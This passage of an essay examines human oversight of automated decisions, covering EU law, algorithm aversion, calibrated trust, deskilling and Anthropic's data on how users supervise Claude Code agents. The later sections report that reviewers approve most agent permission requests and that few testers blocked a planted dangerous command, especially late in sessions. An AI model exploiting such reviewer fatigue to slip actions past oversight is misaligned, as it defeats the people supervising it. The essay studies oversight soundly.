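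The Commission's other explanations in 1992 suggest that it was also concerned about unequal power. It would have let banks approve loans by computer but wanted safeguards for refusals, such as a "flesh-and-blood" study of the application. If it had mainly distrusted the computer's accuracy, it should have worried about wrongly approved loans too, since these can ruin borrowers and cost the bank money. The Commission also rejected the European Parliament's proposal to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented, because it considered consent an insufficient safeguard between unequal parties, such as a job applicant and an employer.

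The Commission also did not object to automation that involved no judgment of a person's character. When a cash machine refuses to pay out because a customer has exceeded the credit limit, the customer may resent the automated decision, but the Commission placed it outside the rule.

Bygrave adds a reading based on dignity, in which being judged by a machine can itself be insulting enough to count as a significant effect. This objection to machine judgement has little to do with accuracy. If the Directive's drafters did find such judgement insulting, the remedy they provided was modest. According to Bygrave, an organisation that faced a successful objection only had to review critically the criteria behind its automated decision, and didn't have to change them or add others.

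In the 1990 and 1992 drafts, the Commission was mainly afraid that institutions would stop listening to people and that officials would stop thinking, and it showed little fear of the machines themselves.

### Why the United States took another path

European and American lawmakers made different rules for similar computers. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, traces the difference to the political and cultural settings in which each made its data protection and privacy law. European countries created a right to a human in the loop to protect the dignity of the person concerned, while US law encouraged full automation as a way to establish the fairness and objectivity of computers.

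The American approach also involves distrust, but of people. If clerks are prejudiced or inconsistent, a computer that treats every file alike can look like a safeguard. A European lawmaker who pictured a helpful clerk and an American who pictured a bigoted one could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same machine. This suggests that the human involvement lawmakers require depends on their opinion of both the machine and the people it would assist or replace.

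Lawmakers have also removed people from processes on purpose. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) cites American railway safety legislation as one example. Crootof and colleagues argue that the law regularly affects whether people stay in the loop. The contrast between American and European law has narrowed since Jones wrote, now that California gives people a right to opt out of some automated decisions.

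### The case that people distrust machines

In *Robophobia*, the American legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that people are biased against machines and that this bias has influenced law and policy. He says people tolerate enormous risks from each other but almost none from machines. He thinks an algorithm should be judged by whether it outperforms the current way of doing a task, not by whether it has flaws.

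Self-driving cars are one of the main examples. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the governor of Arizona shut down the test programme. Human drivers killed 1,010 people on Arizona's roads that year without any comparable change of policy. Woods also cites Tesla's figures, which show one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven using its semi-autonomous technology. The average for American cars was one every 492,000 miles.

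These comparisons are weaker than they look. Uber's test cars had driven a tiny fraction of the miles that Arizona's drivers do, so a single death could mean a much higher death rate. Tesla's system was semi-autonomous, with a driver expected to supervise it, and people tend to use such systems on motorways, where accidents are rarer per mile. If the figures show anything about safety, it is the safety of a person and a machine working together, so they are hardly an argument against human oversight.

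The evidence from medicine is more direct. Woods cites studies in which patients were less willing to book an appointment for a diagnosis by a machine, would pay considerably more for a human provider, and preferred a human even when researchers told them the human was less effective. In a 2018 survey of more than 2,000 patients, only 36% would have agreed to robot-assisted surgery. In another study, people rated doctors who used computerised aids as worse at diagnosis than doctors who relied on experience and intuition.

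Some hostility to machines is more simply explained by workers' wish to protect their jobs and pay. In 2014 an American nurses' union ran advertisements in which a robotic nurse called FRANK misdiagnosed a patient, who then lost a leg, and told him that he was pregnant. Woods presents the campaign as robophobia, but the union also had jobs to protect. The Luddites, who broke textile machines in early nineteenth-century England, are a similar case. Bhorat (2023) points out in *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI* that they opposed only machines meant to cut production costs by reducing hours or wages, so their quarrel was with the owners.

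Bhorat regards anxiety about automation as a respectable basis for legal rights, and gives Article 22 of the GDPR as an example. Woods regards it mostly as a bias that the law should overcome. They agree that the anxiety is widespread and affects the law, but disagree about whether it is reasonable.

Woods also counts the movement to ban "killer robots" as robophobia, on the grounds that autonomous weapons could reduce grave human errors. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from that movement, so on Woods's account the vocabulary of oversight is biased against machines. But the campaigners wanted accountability for each attack as well as accuracy, and a more precise weapon doesn't make anyone accountable.

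### Human exceptionalism and the Court of Justice

A milder version of the charge is that the law trusts people too much. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that EU technology law rests on an unstated and naive "human exceptionalism". In their view, lawmakers see machines as unknowable and unpredictable, and people as flawed in familiar ways. The law could therefore preserve bad practices because they are human and overlook improvements that well-designed automation could bring. They also think the AI Act expects almost superhuman abilities of overseers.

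A requirement for human oversight can come from too much faith in people rather than distrust of automation. A lawmaker who thinks the software is excellent, but that any caseworker would be even better, would also require a caseworker. The natural reply to that lawmaker would be evidence that overseers often miss errors, and opinions of the software would matter little.

The same article quotes the EU's Court of Justice, which has repeatedly held that the need for safeguards is "all the greater" when an automated process interferes with fundamental rights. One of these judgments, C-401/19, concerned online platforms' duty to keep copyright-infringing uploads off their services. Taken alone, the Court's wording looks like plain distrust of automation, since the same interference by a person would need weaker safeguards.

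But an automated process differs from a person in ways that have nothing to do with prejudice against machines. A filter, unlike a moderator, can block a huge number of lawful posts before anyone has looked at one. The safeguards in EU platform law also fit poorly with a general distrust of machines. The Verfassungsblog article explains that the rules on copyright and content moderation bring in a qualified person only when a user complains. Every earlier step may be automated, including the first decision, which lawmakers would hardly have allowed if they considered machines unfit to judge.

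### Experiments on aversion and appreciation

If people generally distrusted algorithms, lawmakers might simply be reflecting their voters' feelings. Psychologists have tested this, and the results point in both directions.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants had to forecast, for example, how well business students had done, using information from the students' applications. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including inaccurate ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

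Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and then gave everyone the same advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional national security forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did.

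The two results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against a model after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants knew little about how well the algorithm performed. So people may start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it too far once they see errors. They also seem more willing to favour an algorithm over a stranger's judgement than over their own.

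Overseers are in a situation closer to the one that produces aversion to automation. The caseworker sees the software's mistakes every week, has professional experience, and must weigh each flag against her own judgement. A claimant who has only heard that the agency uses AI may think more highly of the software than she does.

Later experiments also had mixed results. Dutch experiments on predictions of teachers' performance found no special deference to an algorithm. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals were averse to their AI system even though nobody had shown them its errors. People accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify its output.

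None of this supports a general "robophobia" strong enough to explain a body of law. The patients in Woods's examples do seem to dislike medical machines, but that may be because people want sympathy as well as a diagnosis from medicine. None of these experiments tested lawmakers, who can have reasons for requiring human oversight that are unrelated to their own willingness to take an algorithm's advice.

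### Distrust of the people who rely on machines

The AI Act's clause on automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine too easily, is the clearest sign that its drafters also distrusted overseers. A lawmaker who considered people the reliable part of the system would not have needed it. But the clause leaves out algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a machine too little, so it seems to reflect suspicion of both the software and the overseer.

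EU policy paid less attention to people's weaknesses before the Act. *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020) compared three EU policy documents on AI with decades of research on how people work with machines. That research had shown the shortcomings of human control, but the documents did not reflect it. They presented humans and machines as opposed and human oversight as the solution. Koulu warned that this approach would be hard to undo once it was written into legal rights and duties, because critics would then have to argue against an established safeguard.

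Koulu argues that the emphasis on oversight reflects broader fears of losing control, which policymakers present as ethical concerns about technology. This is a kind of distrust, but it differs from thinking that machines make mistakes. Someone can fear losing control to a system because it is so accurate that nobody would dare to overrule it. Koulu's criticism gives some support to both sides, because it portrays policymakers as uneasy about automation and also too confident in the people who were supposed to control it.

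Political theory offers a more deliberate way to distrust overseers, called institutionalised distrust. Democracies hold elections, separate powers and let courts review government decisions because those in power may fail or abuse their position. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka calls it a paradox of democracy that citizens can trust their institutions because the rules assume that those institutions might not deserve trust.

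Applied to human oversight, the idea is to distrust the overseers' abilities and motives from the start and design their jobs accordingly. It covers caseworkers who decide individual cases as well as auditors who look at past ones, since both may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Six principles follow from it, which the welfare agency could put into practice like this:

| Principle | What the agency could do |
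|---|---|
| Justification | Make overseers give reasons for their decisions |
| Periodical mandates | Appoint overseers for a fixed term and review their work before renewing it |
| Collective decisions | Have two caseworkers decide the difficult cases together |
| Limited competence of institutions | Stop the department that bought the software from also auditing it |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let claimants challenge decisions in court, and name the people who must answer for them |
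| Transparency | Publish how often overseers intervene and how often they turn out to be right |

Of the six measures, only auditing and publication would reveal much about the software, and even those are partly checks on people. An agency with excellent software could still need all six, because its caseworkers could be careless and its managers could have targets to meet. The principles come from thinking about public institutions. A private lender could adopt several of them, but it has no voters and may have strong reasons not to publish its mistakes.

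Institutionalised distrust also imposes burdens that grow with each layer. Someone must check the caseworker, and by the same reasoning someone must check the checker. Democracies end this regress by having institutions check each other. For example, a court can overrule a minister, and parliament can change the law the court applies. But in a small agency, the same few people may check one another's work, and colleagues who share an office and a manager are unlikely to be very strict.

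### Healthy distrust of the organisation

Distrust can be reasonable even when a system has passed every test. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a system that predicts people's risk of illness and that independent agencies have certified as meeting all the relevant requirements. A health insurer uses it to raise a customer's premium or refuse cover. The customer has good reason to distrust the system, even if the insurer doesn't overcharge anyone, because the insurer earns more if the predicted risks are too high.

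They call this careful and justified attitude "healthy distrust", and present it as a correction to research and policy on "trustworthy AI". Such work tends to produce lists of requirements, such as fairness, robustness and human oversight, on the implicit assumption that people should trust a system that meets them all. But improving the software doesn't change the insurer's financial interest.

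Adding an overseer may not change the customer's distrust either. If the insurer employs the person who reviews each score, and can dismiss her, the customer can reasonably distrust her for the same reason. A reviewer whom the insurer doesn't pay might help, or a law that stops insurers from using such scores for premiums at all. Paaßen and colleagues accept that healthy distrust may lead people to ask whether automation is desirable in the first place.

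They also reject the common view that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale. Someone can trust a system with the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it with others. For example, the caseworker might leave duplicate claims to the software but still examine every flag that concerns a recent job loss. A good explanation of a system's output can succeed by giving people a reason to distrust the system in some respect, although designers often use explanations to increase trust.

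Saying that oversight expresses distrust of automation is therefore less of a criticism than it sounds. Woods treats distrust mainly as a mistake that leads to deaths. Some distrust surely is a mistake of this kind, as when a patient prefers a doctor to an automated system that is more likely to get the diagnosis right. But the insurance customer is not mistaken to be suspicious, and a law giving the customer a right to an independent review would not be robophobic.

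"Healthy" distrust is hard to identify, however, because everyone thinks their own distrust is justified. One test, based on the insurance example, would be to ask what evidence would remove it. The customer could name some, such as an independent study showing that premiums match actual illness. Someone who would reject the system whatever the study found has either a moral objection to automated judgement or a prejudice.

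### Parliament's exception for harmful interference

In its 2023 amendments to the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed an exception to overseers' power to intervene in a system or stop it, for cases in which human interference "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance" of the system. The final Act has no such exception.

The disappearance of the exception looks like evidence of distrust. Lawmakers who cared only about preventing harm should have liked the exception, since it protects people from an overseer who makes matters worse. If they distrusted machines on principle, though, they should have wanted a person to have the last word even then.

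Lawmakers' rejection of the exception is weak evidence that they distrusted automation, because someone would have had to decide in advance when human interference increases the risk. That would often have been the provider, which designs the controls. A provider could have used favourable test results to justify locking the overseer out. Lawmakers might have rejected the exception because they distrusted providers, without having any particular opinion of the machines.

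Aircraft makers have faced a similar choice. Some use "hard" automation, in which the flight system can override the pilots to prevent human error. Others use "soft" automation, which the pilots can override. Hard automation is safer when the pilot is about to make a mistake, but more dangerous when the system is wrong. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes showed what can happen when a manufacturer misjudges which error is more likely.

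The final text also doesn't oblige overseers to intervene, so a well-trained operator can choose not to press the stop button when stopping would be dangerous. Leaving out the exception therefore matters little if overseers can judge well when not to intervene. Otherwise, the exception might have prevented some accidents, though by taking the decision away from overseers.

Perhaps it is more telling that Parliament proposed the exception at all. At least one of the Act's lawmaking bodies saw human interference as a possible source of danger, so it did not always prefer people to machines.

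### What a law free of distrust would look like

One way to detect distrust of machines is to ask whether a law demands more of software than of an equally reliable person. Suppose a trainee at the welfare agency recommends which payments to stop, and a senior colleague must confirm each recommendation. Nobody would call this prejudice against trainees. If software with the same track record needs the same confirmation, the agency is treating the two alike. If the trainee's record improves enough that she no longer needs confirmation, software with the same record should no longer need it either.

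Article 22 of the GDPR contains no exception for accurate systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight in proportion to the risks, so an accurate system might need less of it, but accuracy alone can't remove the requirement. No equivalent article applies to a caseworker who decides without software, however often she is wrong, though she does face other checks, such as appeals and discrimination law. Bygrave expected Article 15 of the 1995 Directive to matter more for private companies than for public bodies because many countries already gave people broad rights to appeal against government decisions.

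Imagine that the agency has tested three arrangements on the same 1,000 claims. Caseworkers alone make 60 mistakes, the software with a caseworker's review makes 35, and the software alone makes 20. Under Woods's test, the agency should use the software alone, and anyone who wants to keep the routine review would have to justify the 15 extra mistakes. A law free of distrust would allow this. It would also:

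- require the same kind of evidence about error rates from people and from software
- warn overseers against rejecting good advice as well as against accepting bad advice
- keep a right of appeal, because every decision-maker sometimes gets things wrong
- let the agency bring the caseworker back if the software's performance declined.

Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision comes close to this, since it guarantees the quality of the decision rather than the presence of a person.

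In 2015 Jones proposed seven principles for automation, one of which is to compare how people and machines perform a task before moving it from one to the other. In Jones's case studies, laws that simply added or removed a person tended to leave the value they were meant to protect more exposed than before.

Jones illustrates a better approach with a 2005 online chess tournament, in which two amateurs with ordinary computers beat grandmasters and a supercomputer because they had a better process for working with their machines. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. A law that had required human partners in 2005 because they improved play would no longer be justified, so a neutral law would need regular retesting.

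Even a neutral law could treat software somewhat differently from people, because equal error rates can hide unequal patterns of error. Suppose the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and caseworkers and software would each get 2% of them wrong. If the caseworkers' 2,000 mistakes are scattered at random, about 100 of them will affect the 5,000 claimants who have recently lost a job. If the software handles such claims badly, 1,500 of its 2,000 mistakes might fall on that group, affecting 30% of it. Caseworkers can share a weakness too, but a single program applies the same weakness to every file in the country. Extra safeguards against this would respond to how software fails, and someone could support them while thinking that software fails less often than people do.

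Lawmakers can also keep a person involved without doubting the software's accuracy. Koulu finds a close connection between human agency and the legitimacy of legal decisions, and cites the philosopher John Danaher's view that legitimate procedures must let people understand them and take part in them. Many countries keep juries without claiming that they are the most accurate way to establish the facts. Someone who thinks about benefit decisions in this way could accept all the agency's test results and still want a caseworker to decide, however accurate the software became.

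## Can oversight build trust between people and machines?

The welfare agency's caseworker helps prevent benefits from being stopped wrongly. She also learns when to rely on the software by following up its flags and hearing how the cases turned out. If people need to interact with AI before anyone can trust it for good reasons, this experience can help build that trust.

Oversight can build well-founded trust only if experience with a system brings people's trust closer to what its reliability justifies. Experience may instead simply make people trust the system more, whether or not it is reliable.

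### Use, misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways in which automation can fit into people's work:

| Term | What it means | At the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Use | People choose to switch automation on or off | The caseworker uses the software for duplicate claims and works without it on recent job losses |
| Misuse | People rely on automation too much | She confirms a flag without looking at the date of the payroll record |
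| Disuse | People neglect automation or use it too little | After a run of false flags, she ignores good ones |
| Abuse | Designers and managers automate tasks without due regard for how this affects people's performance | The director automates the investigations and leaves her only the flags to confirm |

Automation bias leads to what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse, and algorithm aversion leads to what they call disuse. In the AI Act, "misuse" instead means using a system in a way its provider did not intend.

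According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because whoever set the alarm's threshold ignored how rare the problem is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 90 of them and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest claims. Only about 15% of its 585 flags are then correct. A caseworker who stops taking the flags seriously is right that most of them are wrong, but she will also miss most of the 90 frauds. Telling her to trust the software more would cause wrongful stoppages, so the agency should change the threshold instead.

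Abuse may be the most relevant category for lawmakers, because a law that simply adds a person to an automated process can cause it. The person gets whatever work the machine doesn't do, whether or not anyone can do that work well.

### Trust that matches the system

Both errors have had serious consequences. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

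Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. Someone who trusts a person or a machine expects it to help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour and can differ from trust. The caseworker has only fifteen seconds per flag, so she relies on the software whether or not she trusts it. A colleague who trusts it may still check every file because the manager insists. The agency's logs record only reliance, so a high rate of confirmed flags is poor evidence that caseworkers have come to trust the software.

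Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two finer measures:

- Resolution is how far someone's trust changes when the system's capability changes. A caseworker has poor resolution if she trusts software that is wrong 2% of the time only slightly more than software that is wrong 20% of the time.
- Specificity is how far her trust distinguishes between the system's functions, or between one moment and another. For instance, she might trust the software less in the week after an update.

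A caseworker's trust in a system can be right on average and still lack specificity. Suppose half of the system's flags concern duplicate claims, where 99% are correct, and half concern undeclared wages, where 61% are correct. Overall, 80% are correct. If she assumes every flag is 80% likely to be correct, she trusts the duplicate-claim flags too little and the wage flags too much.

Trust can rest on a system's performance (how well it has worked so far), its process (how it works and whether that suits the situation), or its purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A caseworker who knows only the software's track record may have no warning of a new kind of error. If she also knows that the software compares declared income with payroll records, she can predict, without having seen it happen, that it will fail when an employer reports late.

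People who tend to trust automation may be better at catching its failures than people who are suspicious of it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances, though they think this needs more research.

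Liu and Xu similarly hold that human supervision "should balance the trust and doubt of AI". They would let AI handle routine, low-risk tasks by itself, require supervision for moderate-risk tasks, and confine AI to a supporting role in high-risk ones. Their scheme ranks tasks by what is at stake, whereas calibrated trust depends on how reliable the system is. The agency needs to consider both. Software that is right 99% of the time is probably good enough to sort the post, but perhaps not to stop people's income.

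### Letting people change the result

People may trust a system more readily if they have some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict how well high school students had done on a maths test, expressed as a percentile. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose it:

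| Permitted changes | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | Not tested | 68% |

A third study gave people a second round of forecasting after they had used the model and learned how far off their forecasts had been. Of those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with only 12% of those who had to accept its forecasts as they stood. This is fairly direct evidence that working with an algorithm can build trust in it. However, the second group made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on how bad their own judgement was. Dietvorst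 and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

People also wanted control over forecasts made by humans. In a further experiment, some participants could use another person's forecasts, while others could use an algorithm's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the other person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46% to 69%. If people want to be able to correct human advice just as much as a machine's, the wish to correct a machine is weak evidence that they distrust automation.

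Being able to adjust the model made people more willing to use it, but did little to improve its forecasts. In the second round of the third study, those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, and those who used it unchanged by 18.2. That difference could easily be chance. People who could change it freely were off by 20.3, and people who relied on their own judgement by 24.5. Participants chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the main benefit of letting people adjust the model seems to be that they keep using it.

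Letting people adjust the model's estimates by up to 2 percentiles made them almost as willing to rely on it as letting them adjust by up to 10, even though a change of 2 percentiles can hardly correct a model that is typically off by 17.5. This is worrying for anyone hoping that oversight will produce calibrated trust. In these experiments the model deserved people's trust, because it was better than they were. But a provider of poor software might be able to win over caseworkers in the same way, with a control that makes almost no difference.

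### What a hundred cases can teach

Real control doesn't guarantee calibrated trust either, because serious errors may be too rare for an overseer to learn from. If a system's errors are independent and occur in a share e of cases, the chance that an overseer's first n cases contain no errors is (1−e)ⁿ.

| Software's error rate | No errors in 100 cases | No errors in 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% |
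| 1% | 37% | 5% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically never |

If software is wrong 1% of the time, about 37% of caseworkers will encounter no errors in their first hundred cases, another 37% will encounter exactly one, and 26% will encounter two or more. Although they all use the same software, those who encounter no errors will probably trust it more than it deserves. Those who encounter several may trust it too little, since people tend to lose confidence in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make mistakes.

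If the caseworker checks a hundred flags and finds no errors, she can all but rule out an error rate of 10%, but she has little evidence about whether the rate is 1% or 0.1%. If she thought those two rates equally likely beforehand, she should now be only about 71% confident in the lower one. The difference matters to claimants because, at 2,000 flags a month, a 1% rate means about 240 wrong flags a year and a 0.1% rate means about 24.

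A caseworker also learns only from the errors she notices. If she catches 40% of them, software that is wrong in 1% of cases will seem to be wrong in 0.4%. About 67% of caseworkers like her would notice no errors in their first hundred cases, and their trust could grow partly because they miss mistakes.

Clustered errors make this worse. Flags might arrive in batches of ten from the same employer, with 1% of batches entirely wrong because the employer reported late and the rest entirely right. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 90% of caseworkers would see no wrong flags in ten batches. The other 10% would see at least ten and probably conclude the software is dreadful.

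An agency can learn how reliable its software is much faster than any one caseworker can. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, and twenty caseworkers each review 100 cases, a proper investigation of all 2,000 should find about twenty errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. The agency can also test the kinds of cases where it expects problems. If the software is wrong about 20% of people who have just lost a job, a caseworker who sees five of them has a 33% chance of seeing no errors. If the agency gives her fifty such files with known answers, she should see about ten errors.

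The agency has to explain such an exercise to the caseworker afterwards, or she may come to distrust flags that are nearly always right. This kind of learning depends on records, sampling and someone who reports the results back to her. It is much less likely if the agency just puts her next to the software and waits for trust to develop.

### How people supervise AI agents as they gain experience

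Some of the best data on how supervision changes with experience comes from programmers who use AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. By default, users had to approve each action in advance. They could instead approve everything automatically and interrupt when something looked wrong, a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

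New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from checking every step to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, stating that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are defensible, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91 of every 100 turns run. Some increase was to be expected, since someone who approves each action in advance has less reason to interrupt.

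These figures do not show whether users trusted Claude as much as it deserved, because they don't include how often it made mistakes in the turns users left alone. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching errors. About 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in to supply context or corrections in only about 3 of every 100 turns. Some of the apparent growth in trust may also come from disappointed users leaving before they reach 750 sessions.

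Anthropic's own staff show better signs of calibrated trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Trust should grow when a system improves. However, these staff may know the agent's weaknesses unusually well because their company makes it.

The agent also helped decide when it needed a person. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This could help a caseworker considerably. Suppose the welfare software produces 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong, and marks 200 as doubtful. If those 200 include 80 of the wrong flags, she can concentrate on the doubtful ones, since only 20 of the other 800 are wrong. But she would still need to check a random sample of the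 800 to find out whether the software's confidence in them was justified. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

A second set of figures is less encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most of the permission requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Users may also have rejected some plans that contained no errors because they wanted something different. Still, people seem to think harder about a plan than about a request to run a command when they have already seen many such requests.

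Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and they might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

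The testers got worse at reviewing requests as they approved more of them. Like a caseworker whose first hundred cases had no errors, they had seen dozens of harmless requests, and the next one looked routine. They may have come to trust the agent or may simply have got tired, but the reason matters little to someone whose files a command deletes.

Experience therefore seems to help more when people can choose what to look at and see what happens next than when they repeatedly answer the same question. The agency might get more from its caseworker if she spent less time confirming individual flags and more time reviewing the plan for the week, including which claims the software proposes to investigate and on what evidence. Claimants would then need some other protection against errors in the flags she no longer checks.

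### The practice that automation takes away

A caseworker who knows exactly when to doubt the software must still be able to investigate the claim herself. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation removes the practice people need to keep such skills. When the machine fails, which may be when the task is hardest, the operator has to take over after a long time without doing the work.

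Bainbridge also discussed how hard it is to stay vigilant. Building on this work, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) argue in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* that people monitor a system less actively as it becomes more reliable, and may become less able to respond when it fails. They add that a system's behaviour affects how reliable it appears. For instance, the caseworker might trust the fraud software more if it began attaching a fluent explanation to every flag, even though it was no more accurate. Lehle and Kaesmayr conclude that oversight that depends on monitoring is fragile, and that better training or interfaces can't fix this.

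Lehle and Kaesmayr propose fixing in advance the steps that people must carry out themselves, however capable the AI becomes. In their example, a research method for sorting texts into categories, people choose the concepts, decide on the categories and discuss them with others before an AI agent may apply them. At the welfare agency, caseworkers might have to write the definition of undeclared income and try it out on real files before the software could use it. They would keep practising part of their judgement, but this wouldn't protect a claimant whose case they hadn't foreseen when writing the definition. Lehle and Kaesmayr haven't tested whether the approach improves anyone's work.

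The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* goes further and argues that better AI can make oversight weaker. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may lose the ability to notice a strategic omission. It recommends regular practice without the system, like the flights pilots must make without autopilot. The argument is plausible, but it comes from an opinion piece that doesn't measure how much skill anyone has lost. The piece cites Anthropic's data on AI at work, but notes that Anthropic declines to predict widespread deskilling.

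There is better evidence that skill matters when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. The table shows what happened in sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test:

| How the session ended | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
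| Success, with firm evidence such as passing tests | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | About 80% |
| Failure, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Claude rated both the users' expertise and the outcome from the same transcripts, partly by looking at whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people whose sessions went well may have looked more expert. The comparison is also between different people at different skill levels, so it doesn't show what happens to one person who stops practising.

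Still, if experts are better at recovering from trouble, an overseer who loses her expertise becomes less useful just when the agency needs her. Somewhat reassuringly, users with intermediate expertise did nearly as well as experts on the looser measure of success, so the agency's caseworkers may not need to be experts, as long as they don't become novices again.

Keeping human overseers competent needn't take much time. A caseworker who investigated ten claims a month without the software, at twenty minutes each, would spend about three hours and twenty minutes on them. She could then compare her decisions with the software's, as the Dutch data protection authority has suggested for other reasons. This would maintain her skill and show her where she and the software disagree, although the agency would have to investigate those cases further to learn which was right.

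### Whether the public trusts AI more with a person involved

Claimants can't learn about the software as a caseworker can, because most of them will see only a few decisions and won't know how often it is wrong about other people. Their trust has to rest on something else, and knowing that a person is involved may help.

Experiments suggest that human oversight can build trust in AI. In an online experiment in Japan, published in 2021, Aoki found that assuring people that humans would remain in the decision loop increased their initial trust in the use of AI for nursing care plans. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in In-Mind by Markus Langer and co-authors, reports that a growing number of studies find people more comfortable with AI in high-risk areas when a human takes part. People may expect a human to prevent mistakes, consider their circumstances, show empathy, explain the decision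 or take responsibility for it. Some also think they could persuade a human to change the decision.

A claimant can have all these expectations even if the caseworker doesn't meet them. Langer and co-authors illustrate this with two imaginary hospitals that plan treatment with the same AI tool, DocBot. One uses DocBot by itself, and the other has doctors review its plans. Patients may trust the second hospital more even if the doctors don't make the plans any more accurate, can't explain them and have no authority to change them. That trust is unwarranted, and it may lead the hospital to use AI more widely. According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that human involvement makes people more willing to accept AI, but limited evidence that it reduces risk.

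This objection is hard for the trust-building view to answer. If a nominal overseer reassures the public as much as a competent one, greater public trust isn't a sign that oversight works, and it could even remove some of the pressure on an organisation to make it work. Researchers could test whether competence affects trust by telling one group of people that an overseer catches 80% of errors, another that the same overseer catches 10%, and a third that she can't change the decision at all. If all three groups trusted the system equally, their trust would not depend on the quality of the oversight.

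Langer and co-authors suppose that DocBot is right about 90% of patients and the doctors about 80%, and ask how often a doctor could tell when to overrule it. On these figures, a doctor who always followed her own opinion would make the hospital less accurate. But she might still give patients a good reason for trust. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and that she and DocBot make their errors independently. Of 100 patients:

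- both are right about 72
- only DocBot is right about 18
- only the doctor is right about 8
- both are wrong about 2.

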